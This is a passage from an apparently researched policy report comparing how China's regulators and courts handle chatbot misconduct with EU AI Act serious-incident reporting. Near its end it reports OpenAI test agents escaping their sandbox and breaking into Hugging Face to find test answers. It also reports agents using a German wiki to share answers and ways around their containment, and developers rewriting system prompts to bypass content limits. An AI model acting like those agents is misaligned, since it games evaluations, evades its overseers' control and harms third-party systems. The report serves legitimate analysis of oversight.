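| Yuanbao insults, January 2026 | The user | Yes, the next day | "Low-probability anomaly" | Investigation and unspecified improvements |
| Yuanbao greeting image, February 2026 | The user | Yes, within nine days | Abnormal output in a multi-turn dialogue | Unspecified urgent fix |
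| Tencent agents, October 2026 | Outside researchers | None reported | Unintended behaviour during model testing | Tighter network controls and monitoring |

In all six cases, the company responded only after outsiders had raised the problem. This is partly because a fault that a company found in its logs and quietly fixed would not appear in any newspaper or database, so the table can't show how often companies find problems before their users do.

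Once a case had spread, 360 answered on the same day, and Tencent took one day in January and two in October. Their responses gave little detail, and none of the articles describes a technical report by any of the companies or a follow-up with the results of an investigation. Zhou's account of the watch came closest to a real explanation. It was also the one outsiders could partly check, because the watch displayed the source of its answer.

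The companies announced more specific remedies when the offending content was political or insulted the nation. iFlytek punished people and 360 announced new software, while Tencent promised unspecified improvements after insults to individual users. This pattern is consistent with rules that treat political content as the most serious failure. But iFlytek and 360 also had specific text to delete, which Tencent did not, and six cases are too few to show which explanation is right.

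In the largest product change of 2026, Doubao and Qwen closed user-made characters as the Companion Measures took effect. The change did not follow an incident, yet Doubao told users only that the reason was a "product adjustment", Ma and Zhang (2026) reported in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*.

A fuller explanation is risky for a Chinese company, while a vague apology satisfies most of the public and admits very little. A company that published how often its model produced abuse would also show the regulator how often its safeguards failed. When the Beijing News asked experts about the 360 watch, they said nobody could eliminate such errors entirely, and none of them wanted to be named, according to China Media Project.

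None of the articles on these six cases reports that the CAC or another regulator took public action against the company. The companies may still have told the regulator about the incidents, since reports under Article 14 of the Interim Measures are not public and officials can question a company without announcing it. The public record doesn't show whether Tencent sent the CAC a full account of both Yuanbao incidents or concluded that a private insult was not reportable and sent nothing.

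## Penalties, campaigns and court rulings

Chinese authorities can respond to chatbot misconduct with measures ranging from a private warning to a prison sentence for the chatbot's developers. The milder measures are far more common, and regulators mostly use them against companies that skipped a procedure or people who misused AI. Only a few published cases were about what a chatbot itself wrote, and most of those were court cases.

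### Inspection, blocking and penalties

Article 19 of the Interim Measures lets the agencies that supervise generative AI inspect a service, and the provider must cooperate. If officials ask, the provider must explain the source, size and type of its training data, its rules for labeling the data, and how its algorithm works. It must also give officials the technical help and data they need, which could include the logs of a conversation that went wrong. Because the article has a confidentiality rule, much of what inspectors find will stay with the agency.

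Article 20 lets the CAC have foreign services blocked, which is useful when a fine would be hard to enforce against a company that has no staff or assets in China. The article does not require the CAC to announce a block or explain what the service did wrong.

Under Article 21, agencies must first apply the penalties in the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law, the law on scientific progress, and other laws and administrative regulations. If none of these has a penalty for the breach, the agencies can warn the provider, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the problem by a deadline. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses to comply or the case is serious. Crimes go to the police and the courts. The April 2023 draft also had a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for breaches that no other law covered, but the final text dropped it.

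None of the four laws named in Article 21 has a penalty that clearly fits minor misconduct, such as an assistant swearing at one user, so a company in Tencent's position would probably risk a warning, public criticism or an order to fix the fault. If a companion app abused a user, the company could face a fine of up to 200,000 yuan under the Companion Measures. Of the penalties in Article 21 itself, only public criticism is likely to make users aware that something went wrong.

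### The amended Cybersecurity Law

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, was the first version to mention AI. Cowhig (2026), in *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*, translates the new Article 20 and a newspaper commentary on it by the legal scholar Zou Xuegeng. Under the article, the state supports AI research, training data and computing power, improves ethical norms, and "strengthens risk monitoring and assessment and security supervision". Zou argues that this puts into statute a balance between development and security that the Interim Measures and other rules had already struck.

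The provision describes what the state will do. It gives chatbot companies no new duty and has no penalty of its own, so the higher fines come from other parts of the law. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) puts the new maximum at 10 million yuan (about US$1.49 million) for serious violations.

The law's security duties clearly apply to a chatbot company that leaks its users' data. Its rule on banned content fits chatbots less well, because it requires network operators to manage information that their users publish, and a chatbot's answers come from the company's own model. A regulator would probably say that a company can't have a lighter duty for text its model writes than for text its users post. That seems right as policy, but a company facing the maximum fine would have reason to argue that the wording doesn't cover its chatbot's answers.

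Even a fine of 10 million yuan would be small for Tencent or ByteDance. They would lose far more if regulators ordered them to suspend Yuanbao or Doubao for a month, or if their next filing ran into problems.

### Labels and the April 2026 action

Failing to label AI content is one of the easiest breaches for a regulator to prove. In March 2025, the CAC and three other departments issued the AI Labelling Measures, which took effect that September with a mandatory technical standard, GB 45438-2025.

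The Measures require two kinds of label. An explicit label is one people can see or hear, such as a line of text on a picture. An implicit label is data inside the file that identifies the content as AI-generated and gives the provider's name or code and a number for the item. Services must add both when they generate content, according to China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026). Social media platforms must check uploaded files for implicit labels and add a prominent warning to anything they confirm or suspect is AI-generated. Users must declare AI content when they post it.

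Labels help only a little with chatbot misconduct. A visible label shows readers that a machine wrote something but not that it is false. The implicit label could be more useful after an incident, because it could help investigators trace a fake picture online to the service that made it. But a screenshot of a chat, like those that exposed Yuanbao's January insults, doesn't contain the original file's hidden data.

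In April 2026, according to Mills, the CAC had local authorities act against three popular apps that had not met the labelling requirements: Jianying, a video editor; Maoxiang, ByteDance's companion app; and Jimeng AI, which generates images and video. The authorities issued warnings and orders to correct the problem. This account comes from a trade news site, which is weaker evidence than an official notice, and it mentions no fines. The case is unusual because the apps' full names became public, but it concerned missing labels, not how the apps treated their users.

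### The 2026 campaign

Chinese internet regulators do much of their enforcement through campaigns, in which offices across the country spend several months on one problem. In 2025 the CAC ran a campaign against the abuse of AI. It first targeted AI products, including services that had not filed with regulators and tools that make fake nude pictures, and then rumours, impersonation and other misuse.

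The 2026 campaign had a similar range. Xinhua reported that by 2 September, authorities had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against over 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. These totals do not separate what chatbots said to users from what people made with AI and posted. They are also hard to compare with other official figures. In July, China Daily reported that a recent CAC crackdown had cleared more than 6 million pieces of illegal information. That is more than the September total, so the two figures must come from different campaigns or counting methods.

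The CAC's notice of 2 September describes seven groups of cases. Six involve people who used AI to make or spread content, and these list 23 social media accounts. The account holders had turned classic novels into lurid videos, faked disaster scenes, put public figures' faces on suggestive dances, made disturbing cartoons for children and run automated accounts that posed as real people.

Only the seventh group is about AI services themselves. It covers the four platforms whose AI characters produced obscene or otherwise harmful material. The notice refers to the characters' cover images, profiles and generated dialogue together, although on many such platforms users choose the images and write the profiles while the model writes the dialogue. The notice does not quote any of the dialogue or separate harmful material generated by the model from material supplied by users.

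The same notice presents Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot as good examples. But a newspaper account, 羊城派's *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改，AI乱象整治已清理违规信息561万余条* (2026), reports that regulators had urged the four to inspect themselves and get better at detecting and blocking content harmful to minors. Its headline uses the word for "rectification" (整改). Regulators may well have been privately pressing the companies they praised in the notice.

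Local offices also preferred to correct companies individually. The Zhejiang CAC office gave major platforms tailored compliance advice, and the Guangdong office directly pressed the operators of several apps to fix violations. The notice does not name the platforms or apps. This approach probably fixes faults faster than formal proceedings would, but users have no way to find out what the faults were.

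### The CAC's cases of 15 September

Two weeks later the CAC published ten penalty cases in *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026). Most did not involve AI. They included cases against a hospital with hundreds of unrepaired security flaws, a running app that demanded too many permissions, and a property company that secretly collected customers' facial data.

Two cases involved chatbots. Regulators ordered a company in Sichuan to take offline a small app inside WeChat that offered AI chat and image generation, because the company had put no visible or hidden labels on its output and had not met the security assessment requirements. A company in Jiangsu ran two websites that resold access to several companies' models, a business known in Chinese as an "API transfer station", and offered chat and question answering without the required security assessment. The local CAC office warned the company and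 ordered it to correct the breach and deal strictly with those responsible.

In both cases the CAC wrote that the service posed a "content security risk", but it did not claim that either chatbot had produced illegal content. The companies broke rules meant to prevent bad output, and regulators could act without finding any. This is sensible if the aim is prevention, and missing paperwork is much easier to prove than a pattern of bad answers. But it also means the published penalties reveal very little about how Chinese chatbots fail.

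Another case in the list involved the incident reporting rules. A Shanghai electronics company had left a weak administrator password on its website since 2020. In April 2026 an attacker got in and planted code that filled search results for the site with illegal material. The company did not activate its emergency plan, fix the damage promptly or report the incident in time, and the local CAC office fined it. Neither September notice mentions a company that failed to report its own chatbot's illegal output under Article 14 of the Interim Measures.

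Regulators imposed fines in six of the ten cases, but in neither of the chatbot cases. The CAC did not disclose the amount of any fine. It identified each company only by its region and type of business, as in "a certain technology company in Sichuan". For some of the other cases it reported the scale, such as 2,400 stolen documents or 5,000 face records, but it did not say how many people had used the two chatbots.

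The two September notices together contain 17 cases or groups of cases. Only the one about the four character platforms concerns anything a chatbot wrote.

The CAC described the examples in its campaign notice as a warning to others. The warning works without company names, since another developer can learn from the Sichuan case that it needs labels and an assessment. Masking names also spares a small company lasting damage over a fault it has fixed. But someone who used the Sichuan app would need the name to know that the case concerned them.

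### The chatbot that promised 100,000 yuan

The Hangzhou Internet Court's ruling on the chatbot that gave false information about a university campus, discussed earlier in connection with Article 14, describes the incident in much more detail than any of the CAC's notices. 浙江法治报 reported that the chatbot promised 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. When the user then gave it the admissions information from the university's website, it admitted the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, which he did.

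The court held that the chatbot's promise of money did not bind the company, because an AI is not a legal person and cannot make a binding promise, either for itself or as its provider's agent. The company had not used the chatbot to announce an offer or done anything else to suggest that it would be bound by the chatbot's words. Given ordinary business practice, a user also could not reasonably rely on a promise that the model had generated at random.

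The user also claimed that the false answer had harmed him. The court treated the chatbot as a service rather than a product. A service provider is normally liable only if it has done something wrong, whereas the maker of a defective product can be liable without being at fault. The court reasoned that a general chatbot has no single purpose against which to test its quality, that information is not usually highly dangerous, and that the provider can't foresee or control every answer. It also thought that liability without fault could hold back the industry.

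The user was claiming for a lost opportunity and the cost of checking the facts, so the court asked whether the company had broken a duty of care. The court found that the company had done enough by putting warnings about errors on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface, and by enabling the chatbot to look up documents before answering. It also found no proof that the user had suffered any loss, or that the false answer had affected his decision about where to apply.

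Xiao, the head of the court's cross-border trade division, warned in the same newspaper that strict liability at this stage could have a "chilling effect" on innovation, and advised the public to treat chatbots as aids, not authorities. That advice is reasonable for a question about a university campus, which the user could check on a website, but it is much less helpful to someone asking at night about a lump on their body. The duty to warn that the court recognized could cover such cases, because it includes a timely, specific warning where the user has a major interest at stake.

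Neither side appealed. Liang dates the ruling to January 2026, while Song and Wang, in a law firm's note, date it to December 2025. The newspaper did not identify the company or the chatbot.

### Alien Chat

The most serious case so far ended on 3 December 2026, when the Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court upheld the prison sentences of two people behind the companion app Alien Chat. One got four years and the other 18 months. According to *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变* (Beijing News, 2026), this is the first case in China in which an AI service provider went to prison over pornography.

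Alien Chat ran on a language model from outside China and appeared in app stores in June 2023. It offered young people intimacy and emotional support. Police detained the two in April 2024 after users complained. By then the app had more than 116,000 registered users, about 24,000 of whom had paid membership fees totaling over 3.63 million yuan.

Police experts examined the chats of 150 randomly chosen paying users. They judged 3,618 of the 12,495 chats (about 29%) obscene, and 141 users had at least one such chat, according to the Yangtse Evening Post's *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026). The sample left out people who had never paid, so the rate for all users may have been lower.

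The Xuhui District People's Court convicted the two in September 2025 of making obscene material for profit. It found that they had repeatedly rewritten the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, to get around the model's limits on sexual content. It held that the model would not have kept producing obscene text without those changes. *AI software under lens for facilitating porn talk* (Cao, 2026), a China Daily article, adds that the court also held the lack of a security assessment and filing against them. The two knew about the Interim Measures but had completed neither step, and they had not checked whether the service's output was legal. The Jiangsu reseller got only a warning for skipping an assessment, but in this criminal trial the same omission helped to show that the defendants had ignored their duties.

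Zhou Xiaoyang, a lawyer for one defendant, argued that his client had changed the prompts to make the characters livelier and better at meeting emotional needs, and that the app was already running before the Interim Measures appeared. He also wanted the court to test by experiment whether the prompts had caused the output, according to 网易's *大量用户跟AI聊天内容“涉黄”，App开发者、运营者被判刑* (2026), a reposted Southern Metropolis Daily report. The experiment was a good idea because, if the model had written much the same text without the prompts, the case for calling the two defendants its makers would have been much weaker.

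The appeal court adjourned in January 2026 because of the technical question. At a second hearing in May, an expert chosen by the court testified on matters such as whether the model had obvious defects.

Lawyers had argued from the start about which offence applied. At different stages the authorities treated the case as making obscene material, disseminating it, both, and illegal use of an information network. Prosecutors finally charged the pair with dissemination, but the trial court convicted them of making the material. The appeal court changed the conviction to "making and disseminating" and left the sentences unchanged. The reports published that day give the new charge but not the court's reasons.

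The court used both "making" and "disseminating", a choice that matters beyond this case. "Making" treats the company as the author of what its chatbot writes, much as Article 9 of the Interim Measures does, while "disseminating" fits a company that passes on material from elsewhere. The court's wording therefore keeps the idea that a developer can be the author of a private conversation that a user started.

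Some critics asked whether a private chat between an adult and a machine harms anyone. Xu Hao, a Beijing lawyer, told China Daily that the chats may look private but the platform is open to the public, and that minors are especially at risk. His point about minors is strong where an app has weak age checks, but it doesn't explain why the number of obscene chats with adults should count toward a crime.

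### A similar case in Yuyao

A court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, had meanwhile dealt with a more blatant version of the same conduct. Legal Daily's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026) reports that Zheng, formerly a leading AI programmer at a large games company, and five others built a service that produced sexual chats and images for paying users. The service opened on a foreign platform in January 2025 and generated more than 370,000 still images. Investigators sampled 12,500 of them and judged over 9,000 obscene. The six took in only about US$24,000. The court sentenced them to prison terms ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months, and none appealed.

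The defendants pointed out that users had picked the characters and typed the instructions. The court answered that users could act only within a framework the defendants had built, so the defendants had real control over the output and directly caused it. Zhu Zhanglin, the judge who handled the case, said that technological neutrality did not excuse crime.

She also thought courts should be careful with the old practice of measuring the seriousness of the crime by the quantity of material. An AI can quickly produce thousands of images, so this practice could lead to sentences that are far too long. She wanted courts to distinguish bulk production from images made on request, and public distribution from closed exchanges.

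In both criminal cases, the developers had deliberately broken a model's safeguards to make money. The reasoning in those cases does not easily extend to a company whose chatbot sometimes produces an obscene line despite real efforts to prevent it. For instance, it could not support a conviction over Yuanbao's New Year greeting unless somebody at Tencent had wanted the chatbot to produce it.

### When the user is liable

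Courts have also held users responsible. In March 2026 a Beijing court ruled against a person who had made AI-generated videos about a dead livestreaming host. The videos claimed the host had relied on pills and alcohol to work and had been under pressure to stream 15 hours a day. The host's agency sued over damage to its own reputation and won an apology and compensation, China Daily reported in July.

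The court held that people must check AI-generated content before they publish it. The user had also failed to label the videos or cite sources. Wu Jiao, the presiding judge, said nobody could use AI as an excuse for publishing something false or illegal.

The ruling makes sense for a person who chose to post videos about someone else, but it would be harsh on a user who believed a private answer and acted on it alone. The report does not identify the AI tool or state whether the tool invented the claims or the user supplied them, so we cannot tell from this case how the tool behaved.

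Companies that supply such tools can be liable too. In a Hangzhou case, two companies ran AI writing tools that produced fake recommendations for a social media platform. The OECD's *China's First AI-Generated Fake Review Case Ruled* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press coverage, reports that the court found unfair competition, ordered the companies to stop the service and awarded 100,000 yuan in damages. The tools were meant to produce such text, so the harmful output was not a malfunction.

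### The Supreme People's Court's Opinion

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court published a 24-article Opinion on disputes involving AI, meant to make rulings more consistent. The court's announcement, *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), explains that the Opinion applies existing laws, such as the Civil Code, to new problems.

The Opinion follows the Hangzhou court in requiring someone harmed by AI to show that the other side was at fault, unless a law provides otherwise. *以人为本智能向善* (2026), an article in People's Court Daily, explains how this works when a chatbot damages someone's reputation or privacy. If the injured person notifies the provider and the provider does not promptly take necessary steps, such as stopping the chatbot from repeating the content, it is liable for the harm.

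The same approach applies when a user deliberately tricks a chatbot into producing the content. The user is liable, and so is a provider that ignores a notice. Zhou Jiahai, head of the court's research office, defended the rule in *AI生成内容侵权，责任谁来担？* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster CCTV. He said a provider can't predict what every user will type or check so many answers in advance, but it can act once someone reports a problem.

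This rule comes from the Civil Code's treatment of online platforms, which normally have to remove a user's post only after a complaint. It is in tension with Article 9 of the Interim Measures, which makes the company the producer of its chatbot's output. The two can coexist because the Opinion covers who pays compensation, while the Interim Measures cover a company's duties to the state. Still, the CAC can treat a company as the author of a false accusation even if a civil court treats it more like a platform in the same case.

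Zhou's argument is convincing about a chatbot's first false answer. Its weakness is that the injured person has to know about the answer. If a chatbot tells a bank employee that a businessman took bribes, the businessman may lose a loan and never learn why. If he did notify the company behind the chatbot, it would struggle to claim that it had not "discovered" the content, so his notice could also trigger the duty to report under Article 14.

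In contrast to the Hangzhou case, a court held a provider liable after its chatbot made up a criminal charge, according to the People's Court Daily article *技术不是“免责牌”* (2026). The article gives no further details, but the contrast suggests that courts are more willing to protect a person's reputation than to compensate someone for lost time. The Opinion also explains how people can ask a court to order an immediate stop to an AI-related violation of their rights, which would help when a lawsuit would take too long.

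The Opinion could force companies to reveal more in intellectual property cases, where a developer that denies infringement must produce evidence such as the sources of its training data, records of the training process and details of how its model works. Xiao Youdan, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told Yicai that this amounts to compulsory disclosure. But the information would go to the court and the other side, and a company would surely ask the court to keep it from the public. Someone suing over a chatbot's insult or false medical answer could not rely on this rule.

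### Do courts disclose more than the regulator?

| Case | Who faced the claim or penalty | Service named? | What the public learned about the output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three apps, April 2026 | Providers | Yes | Labels were missing | Warnings and orders to correct |
| Four character platforms | Providers | Partly | Some was obscene or harmful to minors | Not specified for each platform |
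| Sichuan chat app | Provider | No | Labels were missing | Ordered offline |
| Jiangsu model reseller | Provider | No | Nothing | Warning |
| Hangzhou false answer | Provider | No | What the chatbot claimed and promised, in order | Claim dismissed |
| Alien Chat | Two people behind the app | Yes | 29% of sampled chats were obscene | Four years; 18 months |
| Yuyao image service | Six developers | No | Over 70% of sampled still images were obscene | Just over three to nearly four years |
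| Beijing videos | User | No | The false claims in the videos | Apology and compensation |

Courts disclose much more about what happened. The Hangzhou ruling describes the conversation, the warnings the company gave and why the judges thought they were enough. The Alien Chat case produced an estimate of how often a chatbot generated illegal content, which neither of the CAC's September notices contains. Judges need such details because they have to give reasons and answer the losing side's arguments, while a regulator that publishes a case as a warning can leave them out.

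The courts are little better than the CAC at disclosing names. Reports of the Hangzhou and Yuyao cases also withhold the services' identities. Alien Chat's name is public, but the press uses pseudonyms for the defendants. Much of the detail about that case became public without a court announcement. The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026), a South China Morning Post report, drew on court documents its reporters had seen. Beijing News learned the final verdict from a defendant's family, and the other papers learned it from the defence lawyer. A less famous case might have ended without the public hearing of it.

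Court cases are also slow. More than two and a half years passed between the Alien Chat arrests and the final judgment, though the service had closed at the start of that period. The Hangzhou case took only about half a year, but the model behind that chatbot may well have changed by the end.

The biggest limit is that only some incidents can reach court. Prosecutors need a crime, and a person who sues needs a loss large enough to justify suing. The man in Hangzhou could not prove any loss, even though he had a full record of a chatbot misleading him. Jianghan, the user whom Yuanbao called stupid, would have faced the same problem and had no reputation claim either, since nobody else saw the insult until Jianghan posted it.

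## Serious-incident reporting in the EU

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bases incident reporting on harm, whereas Chinese rules mostly depend on what a chatbot writes. The Act requires two groups of companies to report a "serious incident". Under Article 73, providers of high-risk AI systems report to national authorities. Under Article 55, providers of the most capable general-purpose models report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises those models. As of December 2026, only the Article 55 duty has any practical effect.

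### What counts as a serious incident

Under Article 3(49), an event or fault involving an AI system counts as serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four results. That wording appears in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, an annotated copy of the law. The results are:

- (a) a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- (b) serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
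- (c) a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment

Point (a) matters most for chatbots. It covers any death, but covers harm to health only if the harm is serious. A case would qualify if someone took a medicine dose that a chatbot had invented and ended up in intensive care, but not if they only felt nauseous for an afternoon. The definition doesn't mention mental health, but it doesn't limit "health" to physical health either.

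Under point (b), the disruption must be both serious and irreversible. Read literally, this could exclude a citywide blackout that engineers repaired within a day, although any deaths the blackout caused would count under point (a).

Point (c) is broad because it requires neither an injury nor a "serious" breach. A recruitment tool that rejected women because of their sex would fall under it. So might a chatbot that exposed users' private conversations, since data protection is a fundamental right in the EU.

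Point (d) clearly covers a warehouse robot that starts a fire. It is less clear whether a hacked server or hijacked website counts as harmed property, and this question became important in 2026.

The word "indirectly" broadens all four results. If an AI system misreads a scan and a doctor therefore prescribes the wrong drug, the system has contributed to the harm even though the doctor made the final decision. But one of the four results must have happened, so a near miss is not a serious incident.

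### Article 73 and its deadlines

The Act places strict requirements on high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or if its purpose is on a list of sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants. When a serious incident occurs, the provider must tell the market surveillance authority in the country where it happened. This national body checks whether products follow the rules.

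Providers normally have up to 15 days to report a serious incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or for a "widespread infringement", which is a breach of EU law that harms people in several countries. These limits are much longer than the four hours that China gives most companies to report a serious data leak, but they are maximums. A provider must report immediately once it has established that its system probably contributed to the incident. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a link.

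The 15-day reporting period can start before the provider knows about the incident, because it runs from the day when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of it. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital. If a hospital waited two weeks before telling the provider, the provider could have one day left to report. It could send an incomplete first report and add the rest later.

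The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule is sensible for chatbots because a company that retrained its model straight away could destroy the best evidence of why the model failed.

The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, and it must notify the Commission of every serious incident, whether or not it has acted. If the incident involves fundamental rights, it also informs the public bodies that protect those rights. Article 73 does not require anyone to tell the injured person or the public.

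Some providers have a lighter duty because other EU laws already require them to report incidents. Providers of AI medical devices, for example, report only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73, so they would report a death under the medical device rules.

Article 73 required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft, with a reporting form, on 26 September. According to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the draft clarifies definitions, gives practical examples and explains how the duty fits with other reporting laws. The consultation closed on 7 November 2025. In May 2026 the Commission's page still offered only the draft, and no final version appears to have been published since, so companies should treat it as provisional. The draft covers only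 Article 73, so it would not have settled what OpenAI had to report in 2026.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the AI Act was due to apply. It did not change the wording of Articles 3(49), 55 or 73, so on paper Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026.

But the Omnibus postponed the first three sections of Chapter III, which classify systems as high-risk and set out what their providers must do. Those sections will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The EU said it delayed them because technical standards and many national authorities were not ready.

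The Omnibus does not expressly state what happens to Article 73 in the meantime, but two of its provisions leave little doubt that the article has no practical effect. Until the postponed sections apply, no rule classifies any system as high-risk, so no provider fits the description in Article 73. Under the amended Article 111(2), high-risk systems already on the market when those sections start to apply will, with a few exceptions, come under the Act only if their design changes significantly after that date.

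The maker of a recruitment tool on sale today therefore has no Article 73 duty now, and might still have none in 2029 if it does not change the tool's design. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

### Why an ordinary chatbot is usually not high-risk

Even after December 2027, Article 73 will not cover most chatbots, because the list of sensitive uses does not include answering general questions, writing emails or keeping someone company. The list names particular tasks in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice.

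A chatbot is rarely a safety component of a product either. The Omnibus clarified this by excluding AI used in a product solely for user assistance, convenience or similar purposes, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

A general chatbot can become a high-risk system if it is used for a different purpose. Grading university exams, for example, is on the list of high-risk uses. A company that turned a general chatbot into an exam grader could become the legal provider of a high-risk system, and the chatbot's original maker would have to give it documents, technical access and information about known failures. The original maker can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Many chatbot companies will presumably do so in their terms.

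Companion apps are a borderline case. The list includes emotion recognition, which the Act defines as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. An app might therefore meet the definition if it inferred from the sound of a user's voice that she was lonely, but would not if it relied only on her typed messages.

The Omnibus also added a ban that can apply to ordinary chatbots. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not offer AI that makes child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for that purpose, as well as systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. Companies must report a breach of the ban only if it involves a serious incident.

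### Chatbots built on the same company's model

The Omnibus changed who supervises many chatbots. Under the new Article 75(1), the AI Office alone supervises a system built on a general-purpose model if the same company or corporate group developed both. This includes ChatGPT, which OpenAI runs on its own models. The Office also supervises AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities still supervise some systems built on the same company's model, including AI in regulated products and critical infrastructure and certain systems used by police, banks and courts.

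New Article 75(1a) requires providers of high-risk systems supervised by the AI Office to report serious incidents to the Office instead of a national authority. The reporting deadlines of 15, 10 and two days stay the same.

The paragraph applies only to high-risk systems, so it creates no reporting duty for an ordinary chatbot. If OpenAI offered a version of ChatGPT for grading exams, it would have to report that version's serious incidents to the AI Office, but only from December 2027. A start-up that built the same product on an OpenAI model would report to a national authority instead.

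The AI Office must promptly pass each report to the country where the provider or its legal representative is based, which may not be where the harm happened. If a high-risk system caused a death in Poland and its provider's legal representative was in Ireland, the provider would report to the Office, which would pass the report to Ireland. Article 75(1a) does not itself require anyone to tell Poland.

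The Office's supervision could still make a chatbot failure public even if the company never had to report it. The Office can act on complaints, inspect a company's premises in the EU, and order the company to explain its system and preserve data. If it finds a breach, it must publish the decision's main content, the company's name and any penalty, so users might learn about the failure from the decision.

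### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models so capable and widely used that their failures could harm health, safety or society on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers must track and document serious incidents and report the relevant information and possible remedies to the AI Office "without undue delay". The duty has existed since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026.

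This duty depends on the model, not the product's purpose, so it can cover an ordinary chatbot. If a chatbot running on such a model encouraged a user to kill himself and he died, the model's provider might have to report the death. The provider might have to do so even if a start-up had built the chatbot on a rented model, although it might never hear about the case. Neither duty would cover a companion app running on a small model.

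The Act does not define "undue delay". The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives deadlines for a first report. These deadlines closely follow those in Article 73.

| What happened | Article 73 | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate deadline |
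| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

The Code's reporting periods start when the company learns that its model was involved. While an incident is unresolved, the company should send an update at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. The Code asks for information including the chain of events and an analysis of the causes.

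The Code does not require companies to report near misses on their own. When a company reports a serious incident, it should include any related patterns it has noticed, such as data on near misses. If a model almost escaped from a test environment five times and caused serious harm on the sixth, the AI Office might learn about the first five only in the report on the sixth.

According to the Omnibus, such codes have "limited legal effect" and give companies no presumption that they have complied with the law. A report that misses the Code's deadline is therefore not automatically a breach of Article 55. The Commission could still use the deadlines to judge whether a report was unduly delayed, especially if the company had agreed to them. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI has signed the whole Code, and the Commission published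 a separate reporting form for these models in November 2025.

### OpenAI's first reports

The first known test of the duty came in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in a computing environment with no internet access and some of the usual safety filters turned off. AI agents built on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and one that OpenAI had not released, escaped that environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role five days later (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*).

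*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, confirms that OpenAI also notified the EU authorities. The published accounts give no date for the notification, so outsiders can't check whether it met the Code's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches.

The second report concerned DSEwiki, a little-used German-language website for programmers that anyone can edit. In the spring of 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents left about 18,000 messages there. According to *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026), an AFP report in The Star, they used the site to exchange answers to test questions and ways around the restrictions meant to contain them. Outside researchers published the story on 4 September, and OpenAI confirmed it the next day.

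On 7 September Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told journalists, "We have indeed received an incident report." He would not say when it had arrived. Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* quotes his warning that such reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company plans to take.

One outlet, Euractiv, contradicts this account. Its 18 September article *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* ("OpenAI did not report a security incident") stated that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face breach but not the wiki. Regnier's quoted sentence doesn't name the incident, so Euractiv may have understood him to mean the earlier report. But he was answering questions about the wiki, and both Reuters and AFP took him to mean a report on the wiki. That reading is more likely, but the conflict remains unresolved.

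Euractiv's main story was about a third incident. Researchers had revealed that OpenAI agents targeted RubyGems, an online store of software components, in May and apparently looked for a way to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on the incident, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the claim about the flaw.

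The Commission confirmed the wiki report to journalists but did not publish it. Almost everything the public knows about these incidents comes from OpenAI, Hugging Face and independent researchers.

### Did OpenAI have to report?

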